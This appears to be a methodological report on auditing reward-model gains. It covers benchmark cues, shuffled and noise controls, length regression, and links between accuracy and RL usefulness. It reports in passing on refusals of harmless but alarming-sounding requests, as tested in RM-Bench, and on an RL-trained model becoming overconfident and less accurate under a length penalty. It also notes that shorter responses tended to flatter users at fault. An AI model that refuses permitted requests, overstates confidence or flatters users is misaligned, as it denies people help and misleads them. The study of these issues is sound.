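Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, but part of the drop comes from the four-way format. Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect responses follow bell curves of equal width, with means $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

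$$\text{accuracy on pairs} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad \text{four-way accuracy} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x-d)\,\Phi(x)^3\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative version. A reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would pick the right response out of four only 78% of the time, so the format alone can account for 12 of the 20 points. Gains also change size. A five-point gain on pairs, from 70% to 75%, corresponds to a gain of about seven points in the four-way format.

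An eight-billion-parameter Skywork model had the highest average in the table of leading models, at 84.1%. Precise instruction following leaves the most room for improvement, while Safety and Focus are close to saturated. A three-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 96.0% on Focus, compared with 80.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini was far ahead in mathematics (89.8% against 69.4%). This may be because Focus has a surface cue that small reward models learn easily.

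### Surface cues in RewardBench 2

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searched RewardBench 2 for such cues automatically. GPT-4o read examples without labels and proposed surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. A statistical test then kept the patterns associated with chosen or rejected responses, and a second test on held-out data removed those that did not replicate.

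The paper measures the strength of each association with an odds ratio. In Safety, the odds ratio for responses that open with an apology or refusal was 15.6, and 78% of these responses were chosen. The paper does not give the underlying counts, but the following counts for 135 held-out prompts reproduce both figures.

| Opening of the response | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Apology or refusal | 46 | 13 |
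| Anything else | 89 | 392 |

The odds that a response with this opening is the chosen one are 46 to 13, or 3.54. For other responses they are 89 to 392, or 0.227. The ratio of these odds is 15.6. A ratio of 1 would mean that the opening is unrelated to the label.

The largest odds ratio in Safety is 161, for refusals of requests involving personal information. No rejected response matched this pattern, so the plain formula would divide by zero. Adding 0.5 to each count, a standard correction, gives 161 if 22 of the 135 chosen responses matched. A pattern can have a large odds ratio and still help on few prompts. A rule that picks whichever response matches this pattern, and guesses when none does, would be right on about 37% of prompts. The same rule with the opening phrases would be right on about 47%, assuming the four responses to a prompt are independent.

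Refusal phrases are hardly an artifact in this domain, because it is meant to reward refusing. Each prompt comes with one response that at least partly refuses and three that comply, so the domain can't be used to detect a reward model that favours refusals too often. RewardBench can be used for this, because refusing is wrong in 250 of its Safety pairs.

The cues in Focus are more worrying. Responses over 300 words are more likely to be rejected (odds ratio 6.39), as are those with more than three bullet points (6.11). The reported figures imply that about 90% of rejected responses and 60% of chosen ones exceed 300 words. Picking at random among the responses of 300 words or fewer, or among all four if every response is longer, would be right about 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In most preference datasets, longer responses tend to be chosen instead, so an added feature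 could raise accuracy on Focus just by weakening a learned preference for long responses.

In mathematics, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" has an odds ratio of 22.7 in favour of the chosen response. It is probably a habit of one of the stronger models that wrote the responses. In Factuality, section headings weakly predict the chosen response (odds ratio 2.83). In Ties, responses much longer than the prompt are more often wrong (odds ratio 2.00).

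The search also picks up patterns that are correct answers. In Ties, naming a house from *Harry Potter* has an odds ratio of 3.6. This is more likely because one of the questions asks for such a house than because of annotation noise, which is Ravuru and Srivastava's explanation.

Precise instruction following is the only domain where none of the 95 candidate patterns survived. It is also the domain where Malik and colleagues took all four responses to a prompt from the same model, which removes most traces of authorship. However, the domain has only 160 prompts, so the search could have missed weak cues.

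Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model uses these cues, and a model may not use a cue even when it is strongly associated with the label. In experiments on other tasks, they edited texts to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label, then checked whether a classifier's prediction changed. On one task, neither of the two classifiers they tested relied on the pattern with the highest odds ratio (10.0). An auditor could make similar edits to Focus responses, such as removing the bullet points, and compare how much the reward model's scores change with and without the added feature.

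### Gains that come from one subset

Benchmark averages can hide where a gain comes from. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting model on two preference datasets, Tulu and Skywork. The table shows the best result for each dataset.

| Domain | Tulu data | Skywork data | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 74.3 | 62.9 | −11.4 |
| Precise instruction following | 35.6 | 37.5 | +1.9 |
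| Mathematics | 62.3 | 60.7 | −1.6 |
| Safety | 81.1 | 88.0 | +6.9 |
| Focus | 71.3 | 93.7 | +22.4 |
| Ties | 56.1 | 57.5 | +1.4 |
| Average | 63.5 | 66.7 | +3.2 |

With $K$ equally weighted domains and a change of $g_k$ in domain $k$, the average changes by

$$\bar g = \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k.$$

Focus alone contributes 3.7 points (22.4/6), more than the whole gain, while the average of the other five domains falls by 0.6 points. If an added feature had produced these results, a paper could accurately report a three-point improvement on RewardBench 2, even though the improvement came entirely from a domain with strong length and formatting cues.

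An average can also make a real gain look like noise. If a reference answer raises accuracy in mathematics by 12 points and changes nothing else, the average rises by only two points. But if the models with and without the reference answer differ on 15% of the 183 mathematics prompts, the gain in mathematics is more than four standard errors.

The size of a reported gain also depends on how the benchmark's sections are weighted. RewardBench originally averaged its four sections with older test sets at half weight, which gave ArmoRM 89.0%. Without the older sets, ArmoRM averages 90.8%. Some researchers may count every pair equally, which gives Reasoning 48% of the weight and Chat 12%. A ten-point gain in Reasoning then adds 4.8 points to the total, compared with 2.5 if the four sections have equal weight. An auditor should ask for the accuracy on each subset and recalculate the average for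 both models in the same way.

### How IdeaReward's developers tested for shortcuts

Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAREWARD*, trained a reward model to judge research proposals and published a benchmark for the task, with labels from three sources. To check their result, they measured how well three simple rules perform on the benchmark: picking the proposal with more words, with more mentions of datasets, or with more mentions of baselines (existing methods to compare against).

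| Rule or model | Conference reviews (1,580 pairs) | Citations (827 pairs) | Expert judgments (100 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More words | 50.1% | 48.7% | 55.0% |
| More datasets | 51.0% | 54.0% | 63.0% |
| More baselines | 57.0% | 44.0% | 69.0% |
| Best existing evaluator | 62.8% | 60.6% | 86.0% |
| IdeaReward, Qwen version | 67.8% | 72.4% | 96.0% |

The baseline count differs clearly from chance on both reviews and citations, although Xin and colleagues describe the rules as close to random on both. It scores 57.0% on reviews, which is more than five standard errors above chance and higher than 15 of the 23 existing evaluators they tested. On citations, it scores more than three standard errors below chance. Proposals that mention more baselines evidently do better with reviewers but attract fewer citations. The rule cannot explain IdeaReward's accuracy, which is much higher on both.

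IdeaReward could have learned simply to prefer human writing, because 826 of its 19,670 training pairs treat a human's proposal as better than an LLM's by default. On 50 benchmark pairs that set a human's proposal against an LLM's, the Qwen version was right 98% of the time. A test for this preference used 60 new pairs, each matching a weak human proposal with an LLM's proposal that the researchers had verified was stronger. Always picking the human would score 0% on these pairs. IdeaReward scored 76.7%, so it does more than detect the author. The drop of 21 points may mean that it still relies partly on authorship, or the new pairs may be harder.

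Developers of an added feature could repeat both tests with little effort. For predicted gaze, the simple rules would be to pick the response with more words or the longer total reading time. The reversed set would contain pairs in which the better response takes less time to read.

### Accuracy below 50%

A reward model that scores far below chance has usually learned something that predicts the label, but in the wrong direction. On the same 50 pairs of human and LLM proposals, the eight general-purpose reward models that Xin and colleagues tested scored between 8% and 41%. Guessing would almost never produce a score as low as 8%. Reversing the lowest-scoring model's choices would give 92%, compared with 81% for the best existing evaluator. Xin and colleagues conclude that the reward models are biased towards LLM-generated text. When LLMs had written both proposals, the same models scored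 between 43% and 78%.

Malik and colleagues produced the effect deliberately by training reward models on reversed labels. The worst of these models scored 21.9% on RewardBench. Reversing its choices would give about 78.1%, almost the same as the 78.4% to 78.8% of four similar models trained on the correct labels, so it had learned nearly as much as they had, but with its preferences reversed.

Accuracy on each section helps identify the cause of a score below 50%. Accidentally swapping the chosen and rejected labels should lower accuracy in every section, including easy ones like Chat. A reward model that relies on a cue the benchmark reverses should lose accuracy only in the sections that reverse it. Counting tied scores as errors can lower accuracy in any section.

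A learned preference for longer responses could help explain GazeReward's low text-only baselines on RewardBench. Baselines with that preference would do badly on Safety, where the right answer is often a short refusal. Adding gaze could then raise the overall score by disrupting that preference, even if the predicted reading times were useless. In that case, most of the gain should be in Safety, with little or none in Chat. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues could check this by publishing the four section scores for each model.

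## Controls that isolate what the feature contributes

Section scores can suggest that an added feature works through a shortcut, but different explanations often predict the same scores. Controls can separate these explanations through extra runs, each of which removes one possible cause of the gain and keeps the others. Any gain that remains must have another cause.

### Eight runs and an invented example

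All the runs below should use the same test pairs. Those that train on text should also share a starting model, a tuning budget and a set of random seeds.

| Run | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Text only | The accuracy that the feature has to beat |
| Text plus noise of the same shape | Whether extra parameters, a longer input or random disturbance during training could produce the gain |
| Text plus shuffled feature | Whether realistic feature values help even when they belong to other responses |
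| Text plus real feature | The reported result |
| Feature alone | Whether the feature predicts preferences without the text |
| Length alone | How accurate a word count is |
| Text plus length | Whether the feature adds anything that a word count would not |
| Response without prompt | How much accuracy comes from properties unrelated to the question |

The GazeReward paper lacks the noise and shuffled runs, and the IFLLM study lacks a forest trained on length alone.

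The following figures are invented. A text-only reward model scores 66.0%, the same model with a shuffled feature scores 69.5%, and with the real feature it scores 70.5%. Writing $A$ for accuracy, the gain splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{real}}-A_{\text{text}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{shuffled}}-A_{\text{text}})}_{3.5\text{ points}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{real}}-A_{\text{shuffled}})}_{1.0\text{ point}}.$$

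The feature's content accounts for only 1.0 of the 4.5 points gained. The other 3.5 come from having any extra input of this kind. Without the shuffled run, all 4.5 points would appear to come from the feature.

The content's share of the gain is the smaller part and is also much harder to measure. On 3,000 test pairs with 15% disagreement between models, each difference has a standard error of 0.7 points. The total gain is more than six standard errors, but the content's share is only 1.4 standard errors. Detecting a true one-point difference with 80% probability would take about 11,800 pairs. Each seed of the shuffled run needs a fresh shuffle, because a single shuffle might help or hurt accuracy by luck.

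Subtracting the shuffled run's accuracy can overstate a feature's contribution if the shuffled input lowers accuracy. Suppose the shuffled run had scored 64.0%, the text-only run 66.0% and the real feature 66.5%. The feature would score 2.5 points above its shuffled version, but a developer who added it to the text-only model would gain only 0.5 points. A fair comparison uses whichever of the two controls scores higher.

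Noise and shuffled values are slightly different controls. Random numbers with the same mean and spread as a real feature lack its patterns, such as long predicted reading times on rare words. Shuffled values keep those patterns but attach them to the wrong text. A third control replaces every value with the same constant, which keeps the extra parameters and input positions but adds no randomness. If noise improves accuracy and a constant does not, the randomness is probably reducing overfitting.

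### Noise controls in translation and brain recordings

Tests with noise inputs have undercut similar claims in machine translation. Several systems that received a picture with each sentence reportedly translated better than text-only systems. In *Good for Misconceived Reasons*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021) retrained three such systems with random numbers in place of the picture features. The versions with real pictures beat a text-only system in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the versions with noise beat it in 13 of 18. When compared directly, the picture versions beat the noise versions 10 times and lost 8 times.

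One of these systems has a gate that controls how much picture information enters the translation, and training pushed the gate almost to zero. Wu and colleagues conclude that the pictures had helped by reducing overfitting. A text-only system did about as well once they tuned its weight decay, a standard setting that limits overfitting. Shrinking the text-only model from 49 million parameters to 2.6 million helped even more, raising its BLEU score on one test set from 38.3 to 41.0. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. Adding pictures to the small model raised its score by at most another 0.9 points.

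The same study shows that a useful feature can pass this test. When Wu and colleagues hid the words that name visible things, about 45% of the text, the text-only score fell to 11.4. One of their systems then scored 16.7 with real pictures and 12.1 with noise, so the pictures' content added 4.6 points. *Impact of Visual Context on Noisy Multimodal NMT* (2023), which covers translation from English into Indian languages, reports that replacing pictures with noise did little damage.

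A closer parallel to mouse and gaze recordings is EEG, electrical activity recorded from the scalp, which some models try to turn into text. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, found that such models could do about as well on noise as on EEG, a comparison that earlier studies had left out. Those studies had also given the models the correct preceding words during testing, a practice called teacher forcing, so a model could guess the next word from the text alone. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, report that EEG-to-text models still generally depend on teacher forcing and produce nothing meaningful without it. The paper partly blames benchmarks that ignore how unstable EEG is, so the failures do not settle whether EEG contains usable information about language.

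A feature still needs a noise run even when there is evidence that it resembles human behaviour. Lee and colleagues compared their learned way of spreading reading time over neighbouring words with OB1-reader, a computer model of human reading. The rank correlation was 0.91, but a symmetric spread of matched width reached 0.90. Most smooth curves centred on the current word would probably match human attention about as well, whether or not they helped to predict preferences.

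### Choosing what to shuffle

Shuffling the feature across the whole dataset gives each response the value from another response picked at random. This breaks every link between the feature and the text, including the link through length. If the feature is total reading time and the gain disappears, the gain could have come from attention or just from the number of words.

Shuffling within length bins tests whether the feature adds anything beyond length. The auditor exchanges feature values only between responses of similar length, say 150 to 169 words, so each response keeps a roughly correct reading time. If accuracy falls under the dataset-wide shuffle but not under this one, the feature was useful because it tracked length. The bins have to be narrow because, with 100-word bins, a 110-word response could receive the reading time of a 190-word one, and the lost length information would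 make the feature's other content look more valuable than it is.

Swapping features between the two responses of a pair preserves everything the pair has in common, such as the prompt, the annotator and the recording session. The auditor should toss a coin for each pair and swap the features only on heads. If every pair were swapped, the feature would still predict the label in reverse, and a retrained model would learn that rule. For a mouse recording, this shuffle tests whether the recording shows which response the person preferred or only who the person was. Features with one value per pair, such as annotator identity or decision time, are unchanged by the swap, so the auditor has to shuffle them among pairs instead.

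A feature attached as a separate segment can reveal a response's length even after a shuffle. GazeConcat, for example, places one gaze entry per token between two special markers. A shuffle might give a 200-token response the gaze values of a 120-token response. If the auditor repeats values to fill all 200 places, the number of entries still matches the response's length. Any benefit from length will then appear in the shuffled run, where the auditor may mistake it for a benefit of extra parameters or noise. If the auditor moves the 120 entries unchanged, the segment indicates the wrong length. Padding every segment to the same total length, with padding that looks the same as ordinary entries, removes the cue from both the real and shuffled runs. GazeAdd does not have this problem because it adds gaze values to existing positions.

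The auditor should retrain the reward model on the shuffled feature. Shuffling only the test data takes less compute, but it measures how much the trained model relies on the feature, which can greatly exceed what the feature contributes. In Li and colleagues' picture study, for example, hiding the pictures only at test time lowered accuracy on VLFeedback by 4.6 points, while leaving them out of training as well lowered it by just 1.7.

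### Control tasks and partial inputs

Research on language models has used a related control since 2019. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's internal state. High accuracy may mean that the state contains the property, or just that the probe is good at memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang therefore train the same probe on a control task, in which every distinct word has a fixed but random label. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the formula,

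$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Two layers of one language model gave nearly the same accuracy for parts of speech but very different selectivity, so accuracy alone did not reveal the difference between them.

Critics accept the idea of a control but dispute the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves the task for every word it has already seen, so the task is too unlike real language to be a fair comparison. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probe read from a language model with random parameters. Control accuracy therefore depends on the language model's internal state as well as on the probe, although the method assumed it would depend only on the probe.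 A shuffled feature has a similar weakness, because its effect depends on the reward model that receives it.

Random labels also provide an easy test for errors in the procedure. The auditor randomly swaps "chosen" and "rejected" throughout the dataset, then repeats the whole procedure, including any feature selection. Accuracy should be close to 50%. Clearly higher accuracy means that the procedure lets test labels influence the model, which can happen when features are selected before the data is split. The test will not detect a recording that reveals the annotator's choice, because random labels break that link too.

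A **partial-input baseline** is a model that receives only part of the input a task should require. Such baselines became common in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer should depend on both sentences, but single words can help predict it. Ravuru and Srivastava report that the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction in the MNLI dataset. A classifier that reads only one of the sentences can use such cues, and its accuracy shows how well they predict the answer.

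The feature-alone run applies the same idea to reward models. If the feature alone, length alone, and the two together all score 58%, the feature is probably another measure of length. A low score is harder to interpret. Annotator identity, for example, can do no better than guessing on its own but may still help a model that reads the text.

Leaving out the prompt tests whether a reward model checks that a response answers the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that removing the question from worked solutions changed reward scores relatively little, and less than removing the reasoning steps did. It measured scores, not pairwise accuracy, so the models' rankings of responses could have changed more or less than the scores did.

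A missing prompt also makes the input unlike anything in the training data. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by pairing responses with the wrong prompt. If neither response addresses the prompt, a strong preference between them must come from something else, such as length or formatting. *RRM* adds such pairs to the training data as ties, along with pairs in which an on-topic response beats an off-topic one. Accuracy on RewardBench's Chat Hard section rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell on Reasoning from 94.6% to 90.6%.

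An auditor can test a reward model on wrong prompts without retraining it. Suppose a model ranks 70% of pairs correctly with the right prompt and still prefers the originally chosen response in 64% of pairs with a random prompt. Then 14 of its 20 points above chance do not depend on the prompt. If an added feature raises both figures by the same amount, it has probably not made the model better at judging relevance to the prompt. Some of those 14 points may be legitimate, because a response often reveals the question, and broken code looks broken under any prompt.

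### Matching and regression

If the researchers publish each model's score for every response, readers can also check whether length explains the feature's gain over the text-only model, without training new models. The simplest method is to recalculate the gain on pairs whose two responses have nearly the same length. If the feature helps only because it tracks length, the gain should disappear on those pairs.

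*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) used a subset of this kind to interpret its method for removing biases, patterning. The method estimates how each training pair affects a reward model's errors on the easy, normal and hard comparisons in RM-Bench, then reweights the pairs and retrains the model. Pairs whose chosen response had more numbered lists tended to get lower weights, with a correlation of −0.075. Among the 17,029 pairs whose lengths differed by fewer than 30 words, the correlation was −0.006. The weights apparently depended on length, which lists increase, rather than on the lists themselves.

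Matching discards most of the data, leaving 17,029 of the dataset's 74,508 pairs (23%). Keeping the same share of a 700-pair test set would leave about 160 pairs and raise the standard error of a gain from 1.5 to 3.1 points.

Regression keeps all the pairs. The auditor puts the two responses in random order, subtracts the second response's values from the first's, and fits

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_0 + \beta_r\,\Delta r + \beta_f\,\Delta f + \beta_\ell\,\Delta \ell + \sum_{k}\beta_k\,\Delta s_k\Big).$$

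Here $\Delta r$ is the difference in the text-only model's score, $\Delta f$ the difference in the feature, and $\Delta\ell$ the difference in log word count. Each $\Delta s_k$ is a difference in style, such as the number of headings or bold phrases, and $\beta_0$ accounts for any preference for the response that comes first on the screen. If $\beta_f$ is clearly above zero, the feature predicts preferences even between responses that match in text-only score, length and style. If the feature has a value for every token, $f$ can be the score of the reward model that uses it. *RRM*, by Liu and colleagues, notes that a version of AlpacaEval, an automatic comparison of LLM responses, also controls for length by adding it to a logistic regression.

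Taking differences within pairs is important because a correlation pooled across prompts can hide a bias among responses to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a published method that removes the effect of length from reward scores. With all responses pooled, the method cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now favored shorter responses, and in three of them the negative correlation was stronger than the original correlation.

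Regression estimates the feature's own effect imprecisely when the feature is highly correlated with length. Liu and colleagues prove that when quality and an artifact are perfectly correlated, the data fit equally well whether or not the artifact affects the label. When the correlation is imperfect, a correlation of $\rho$ between $\Delta f$ and $\Delta\ell$ multiplies the standard error of $\beta_f$ by roughly $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is 2.3 when $\rho$ is 0.9. Total reading time and word count may well be that closely related. A nonsignificant coefficient then provides little evidence about whether the feature has an effect of its own.

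### When a control removes a real effect

Controlling for length assumes that length is irrelevant to quality. Suppose a worked example makes an explanation better and longer, and also holds readers' attention. Length matching will drop most of the pairs in which only one response has such an example. The feature will then look useless even though it detected a real difference, an error statisticians call overcontrol.

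Part of RM-Bench consists of harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response answers the question and the wrong one refuses. Wang and colleagues found that with patterning, accuracy on the easy comparisons of this type fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. They traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer was preferred to a short refusal. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset.

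The chosen answers in the 2,112 pairs were longer because the rejected ones were refusals. When Wang and colleagues reset the weights of these pairs to 1, accuracy recovered to 83.0%, and the improvement on RM-Bench's hard comparisons remained. They also found an average weight of 0.56 for other pairs in which the chosen response was more than twice as long but the rejected one was not a refusal. Length therefore explains roughly 60% of the reduction in weight for the 2,112 pairs, and the refusals explain the rest.

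A cruder correction, which Wang and colleagues used as a baseline, did far more harm. It weighted pairs by the difference in word count alone, giving less weight to pairs with a longer chosen response. Unlike in the length-alone run described above, the resulting reward model still reads the full text. The figures are accuracies from single training runs, and those for RewardBench 2 are average scores.

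| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

The length-only model gained 30 points on hard comparisons but lost 41 on easy ones. It had switched from favoring elaborate responses to favoring plain ones, and an auditor who saw only the hard score would have mistaken this for a large improvement. Wang and colleagues matched the strength of the length weights to that of patterning's weights and did not tune it, so weaker length weights might do better.

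An auditor can guard against overcontrol by reporting the gain with and without the adjustment for length. If the adjustment shrinks the gain from five points to one, the auditor should read some of the pairs that account for the four-point difference and judge whether the longer responses were better.

### Edited pairs

Editing a response avoids some of these problems, because the auditor changes one property and leaves the rest alone. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests of text classifiers, a language model edited texts to remove a surface pattern, a short program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked that the correct label had not changed. They counted a classifier as relying on the pattern if its predicted probability of the associated label fell by more than a set amount and the fall was statistically significant. They found ten patterns in MNLI, and one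 classifier relied on nine of them while another relied on six. Both classifiers had trained on the same data, so measuring correlations in that data could not have revealed the difference.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, provide a way to turn edited pairs into a single number. In their linear analysis, the score difference between two responses has a part that comes from relevant properties, $c$, and a part that comes from spurious ones, $s$:

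$$m = w_c^{\top}\Delta c + w_s^{\top}\Delta s.$$

If the two responses are equally good and differ only in a spurious property, $\Delta c$ is zero and the whole of $m$ is spurious. Averaging $m^2$ over $N$ such ties measures how strongly the model relies on that property:

$$E = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} m_n^2.$$

An auditor could calculate $E$ for the reward models with and without the added feature, for example on ties that differ only in formatting. Doubling all of a model's scores quadruples $E$, so the auditor should divide each $E$ by that model's average squared score difference on ordinary pairs before comparing them. If the ratio is higher with the feature, the feature has strengthened a bias, even if accuracy has also gone up.

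The method works only if the edit leaves quality unchanged, which people should check on a sample. The auditor must also recompute the feature for the edited response, which requires a new recording if the feature is mouse movements or real gaze.

### Planting a known artifact

An audit may find no artifact because there is none or because it can't detect the one that is there. An auditor can check for the second case by planting an artifact and seeing whether the audit finds it. *RRM* (Liu et al.) added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to a random 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. A rule that picks the response with the prefix, and guesses when neither response has it, would then be right on 55% of the training pairs.

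They trained two reward models on this data, one ordinary and one with their wrong-prompt pairs. They then had a language model write 8 or 64 responses to each test prompt, added the prefix to some at random, and had each reward model pick the response it scored highest. When 10% of the responses have the prefix, a reward model unaffected by it should pick a response with the prefix 10% of the time. A model that always picks a response with the prefix when there is one would do so 57% of the time with 8 responses and 99.9% with 64. The prefix influenced the ordinary model's picks more than those of the model trained with wrong-prompt pairs.

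An auditor can use the same trick to check an audit of an added feature. The auditor fills the feature with random numbers, then raises it far above its normal range for the chosen response in 10% of the training and test pairs. The feature-alone run should then score about 55%, and shuffling should bring it back to 50%. The auditor can also plant a genuine effect, for example by simulating labels that depend partly on a feature correlated with length, and see whether the regression still finds it. If the regression misses the effect, it is not sensitive enough to show whether a real feature with a similar correlation contributes anything.

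### Biases that replace one another

Showing that a feature has reduced a reward model's reliance on length is not enough, because the model may rely more on something else. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They demonstrated it by training a three-billion-parameter language model against a reward that included a penalty for length:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens in } y}{100}.$$

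As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 8, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the language model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, dropped from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. A likely reason is that hedging adds words and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. These results describe the trained language model, and the study did not measure whether the penalty changed how accurately the reward ranks pairs.

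Other biases are also linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight LLMs to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for model and prompt. A correction that favours short responses could therefore favour flattery, although flattery did not change significantly in the training experiment.

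Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published bias corrections and found that none had enough evidence to rule out substitution, where reducing one bias increases another. A basic check for an added feature is to regress the score differences of the reward models with and without it on differences in length, formatting, stated confidence and agreement with the user. If the feature lowers the coefficient for length and raises the one for confidence, it has shifted the model's bias and may not have improved its judgment.

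### Which controls to run first

The table lists the controls from cheapest to most expensive. "Published predictions" means both models' scores for every response in a public test set.

| Control | What the auditor needs | Are published predictions enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | The test set and a word count | Yes, and even these are unnecessary |
| Length-matched subset | Which pairs each model ranked correctly | Yes |
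| Regression with length and style | Both models' scores | Yes |
| Feature alone; random labels for a small model | The feature values and a few minutes of computing | No |
| Wrong or missing prompt; edited pairs for a derived feature | The trained reward models | No |
| Text plus length, noise or shuffled feature | Several new training runs for each | No |
| Planted artifact | New training runs, then a repeat of the other controls | No |
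| Edited pairs for a recorded feature | New recordings of people reading | No |

If the researchers agree to only one new set of training runs, an auditor should ask for runs in which the feature's values are shuffled among examples in the same length bin. The difference in accuracy between these runs and the reported result measures what the feature's content adds beyond approximate length. An auditor can't separate that contribution from the side effects of adding an input by analyzing published scores alone.

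## Does the gain matter when the reward model is used?

Even if a gain remains after every control, it has been measured only on fixed test pairs. Developers use reward models in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the user sees the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, developers use the scores to train the language model. In both uses, the reward model has to compare responses from one language model, which may be much more alike than the two in a test pair. During reinforcement learning, those responses also keep changing in whatever direction raises the score.

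### Picking the best of several responses

Accuracy should matter most in best-of-N sampling, where the reward model only has to rank. Suppose quality and score both follow bell curves over a language model's responses, with correlation $\rho$. Then

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}, \qquad \text{expected quality of the pick} = \rho\, m_N,$$

where quality is in standard deviations above the average response and $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, about 1.77 for $N=16$. An accuracy of 70% gives a pick 1.04 standard deviations above average, and 75% gives 1.25. A five-point gain would therefore make best-of-16 sampling about 20% more useful, provided that the gain holds on the language model's own responses.

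Most of the evidence suggests that reward models with higher benchmark scores also choose better responses when used. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses from one language model on seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with how well their chosen responses did on these tests. *ToolRM* (2025), which covers language models that call software tools, had 11 reward models choose among 32 responses and reports an average correlation of 0.84 between the results and scores on its own benchmark. The average ranged from 0.62 to 0.94 depending on which language model wrote the responses.

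Results are much weaker for reward models that adapt to individual users. *Personalized RewardBench* reports a rank correlation of only 0.26 between its benchmark and best-of-N results, and at most 0.09 for two older benchmarks. All its rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the study had ranked six reward models. With six, even a correlation of 0.8 would not be significant at the usual 5% level. Anyone who adds annotator identity to a reward model therefore has little evidence that benchmark accuracy predicts how useful the model will be.

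### Why an accurate reward model can teach poorly

Reinforcement learning depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order. In a simplified setting where each response has its own adjustable weight, training changes the weight of response $y$ at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the language model writes $y$, $r(y)$ is its score, and $\bar r$ is the average score of the model's responses. Take three equally likely responses. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 rank them exactly as scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 do, so accuracy is the same, but the first set pushes the language model 40 times as hard.

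In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time a language model needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the reward model's scores over the language model's initial responses, averaged over prompts. Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N sampling, where the spread of scores doesn't matter.

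To test the theory, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models. They used ArmoRM in place of human judgment. They varied how many of each reward model's training pairs came from the language model's own responses, and took the rest from UltraFeedback. They made one more reward model by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the language model's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Variance of scores |
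|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from own responses | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Half from own responses | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| None from own responses | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The compressed version improved the language model significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the prompts, the variance of the scores correlated with the improvement at 0.83, while accuracy on UltraFeedback correlated with it at −0.51. The second correlation is negative partly because the comparison included a perfectly accurate reward model that the researchers had built to improve the language model slowly. Accuracy still matters over longer training, because a high-variance reward model that is often wrong eventually trains the language model toward worse responses.

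The first and third rows matter most for auditing an added feature. On UltraFeedback, the third reward model is 13 points better than the first, but on the responses it would have to score during training, it is 7 points worse. Training pairs caused this reversal, not an added feature, but a feature tested only on a public dataset could have the same problem.

Some training methods reduce the problem of low variance. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common one, divides each score's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. This should undo any uniform compression of the scores, but it can't help when the reward model doesn't distinguish between the responses at all.

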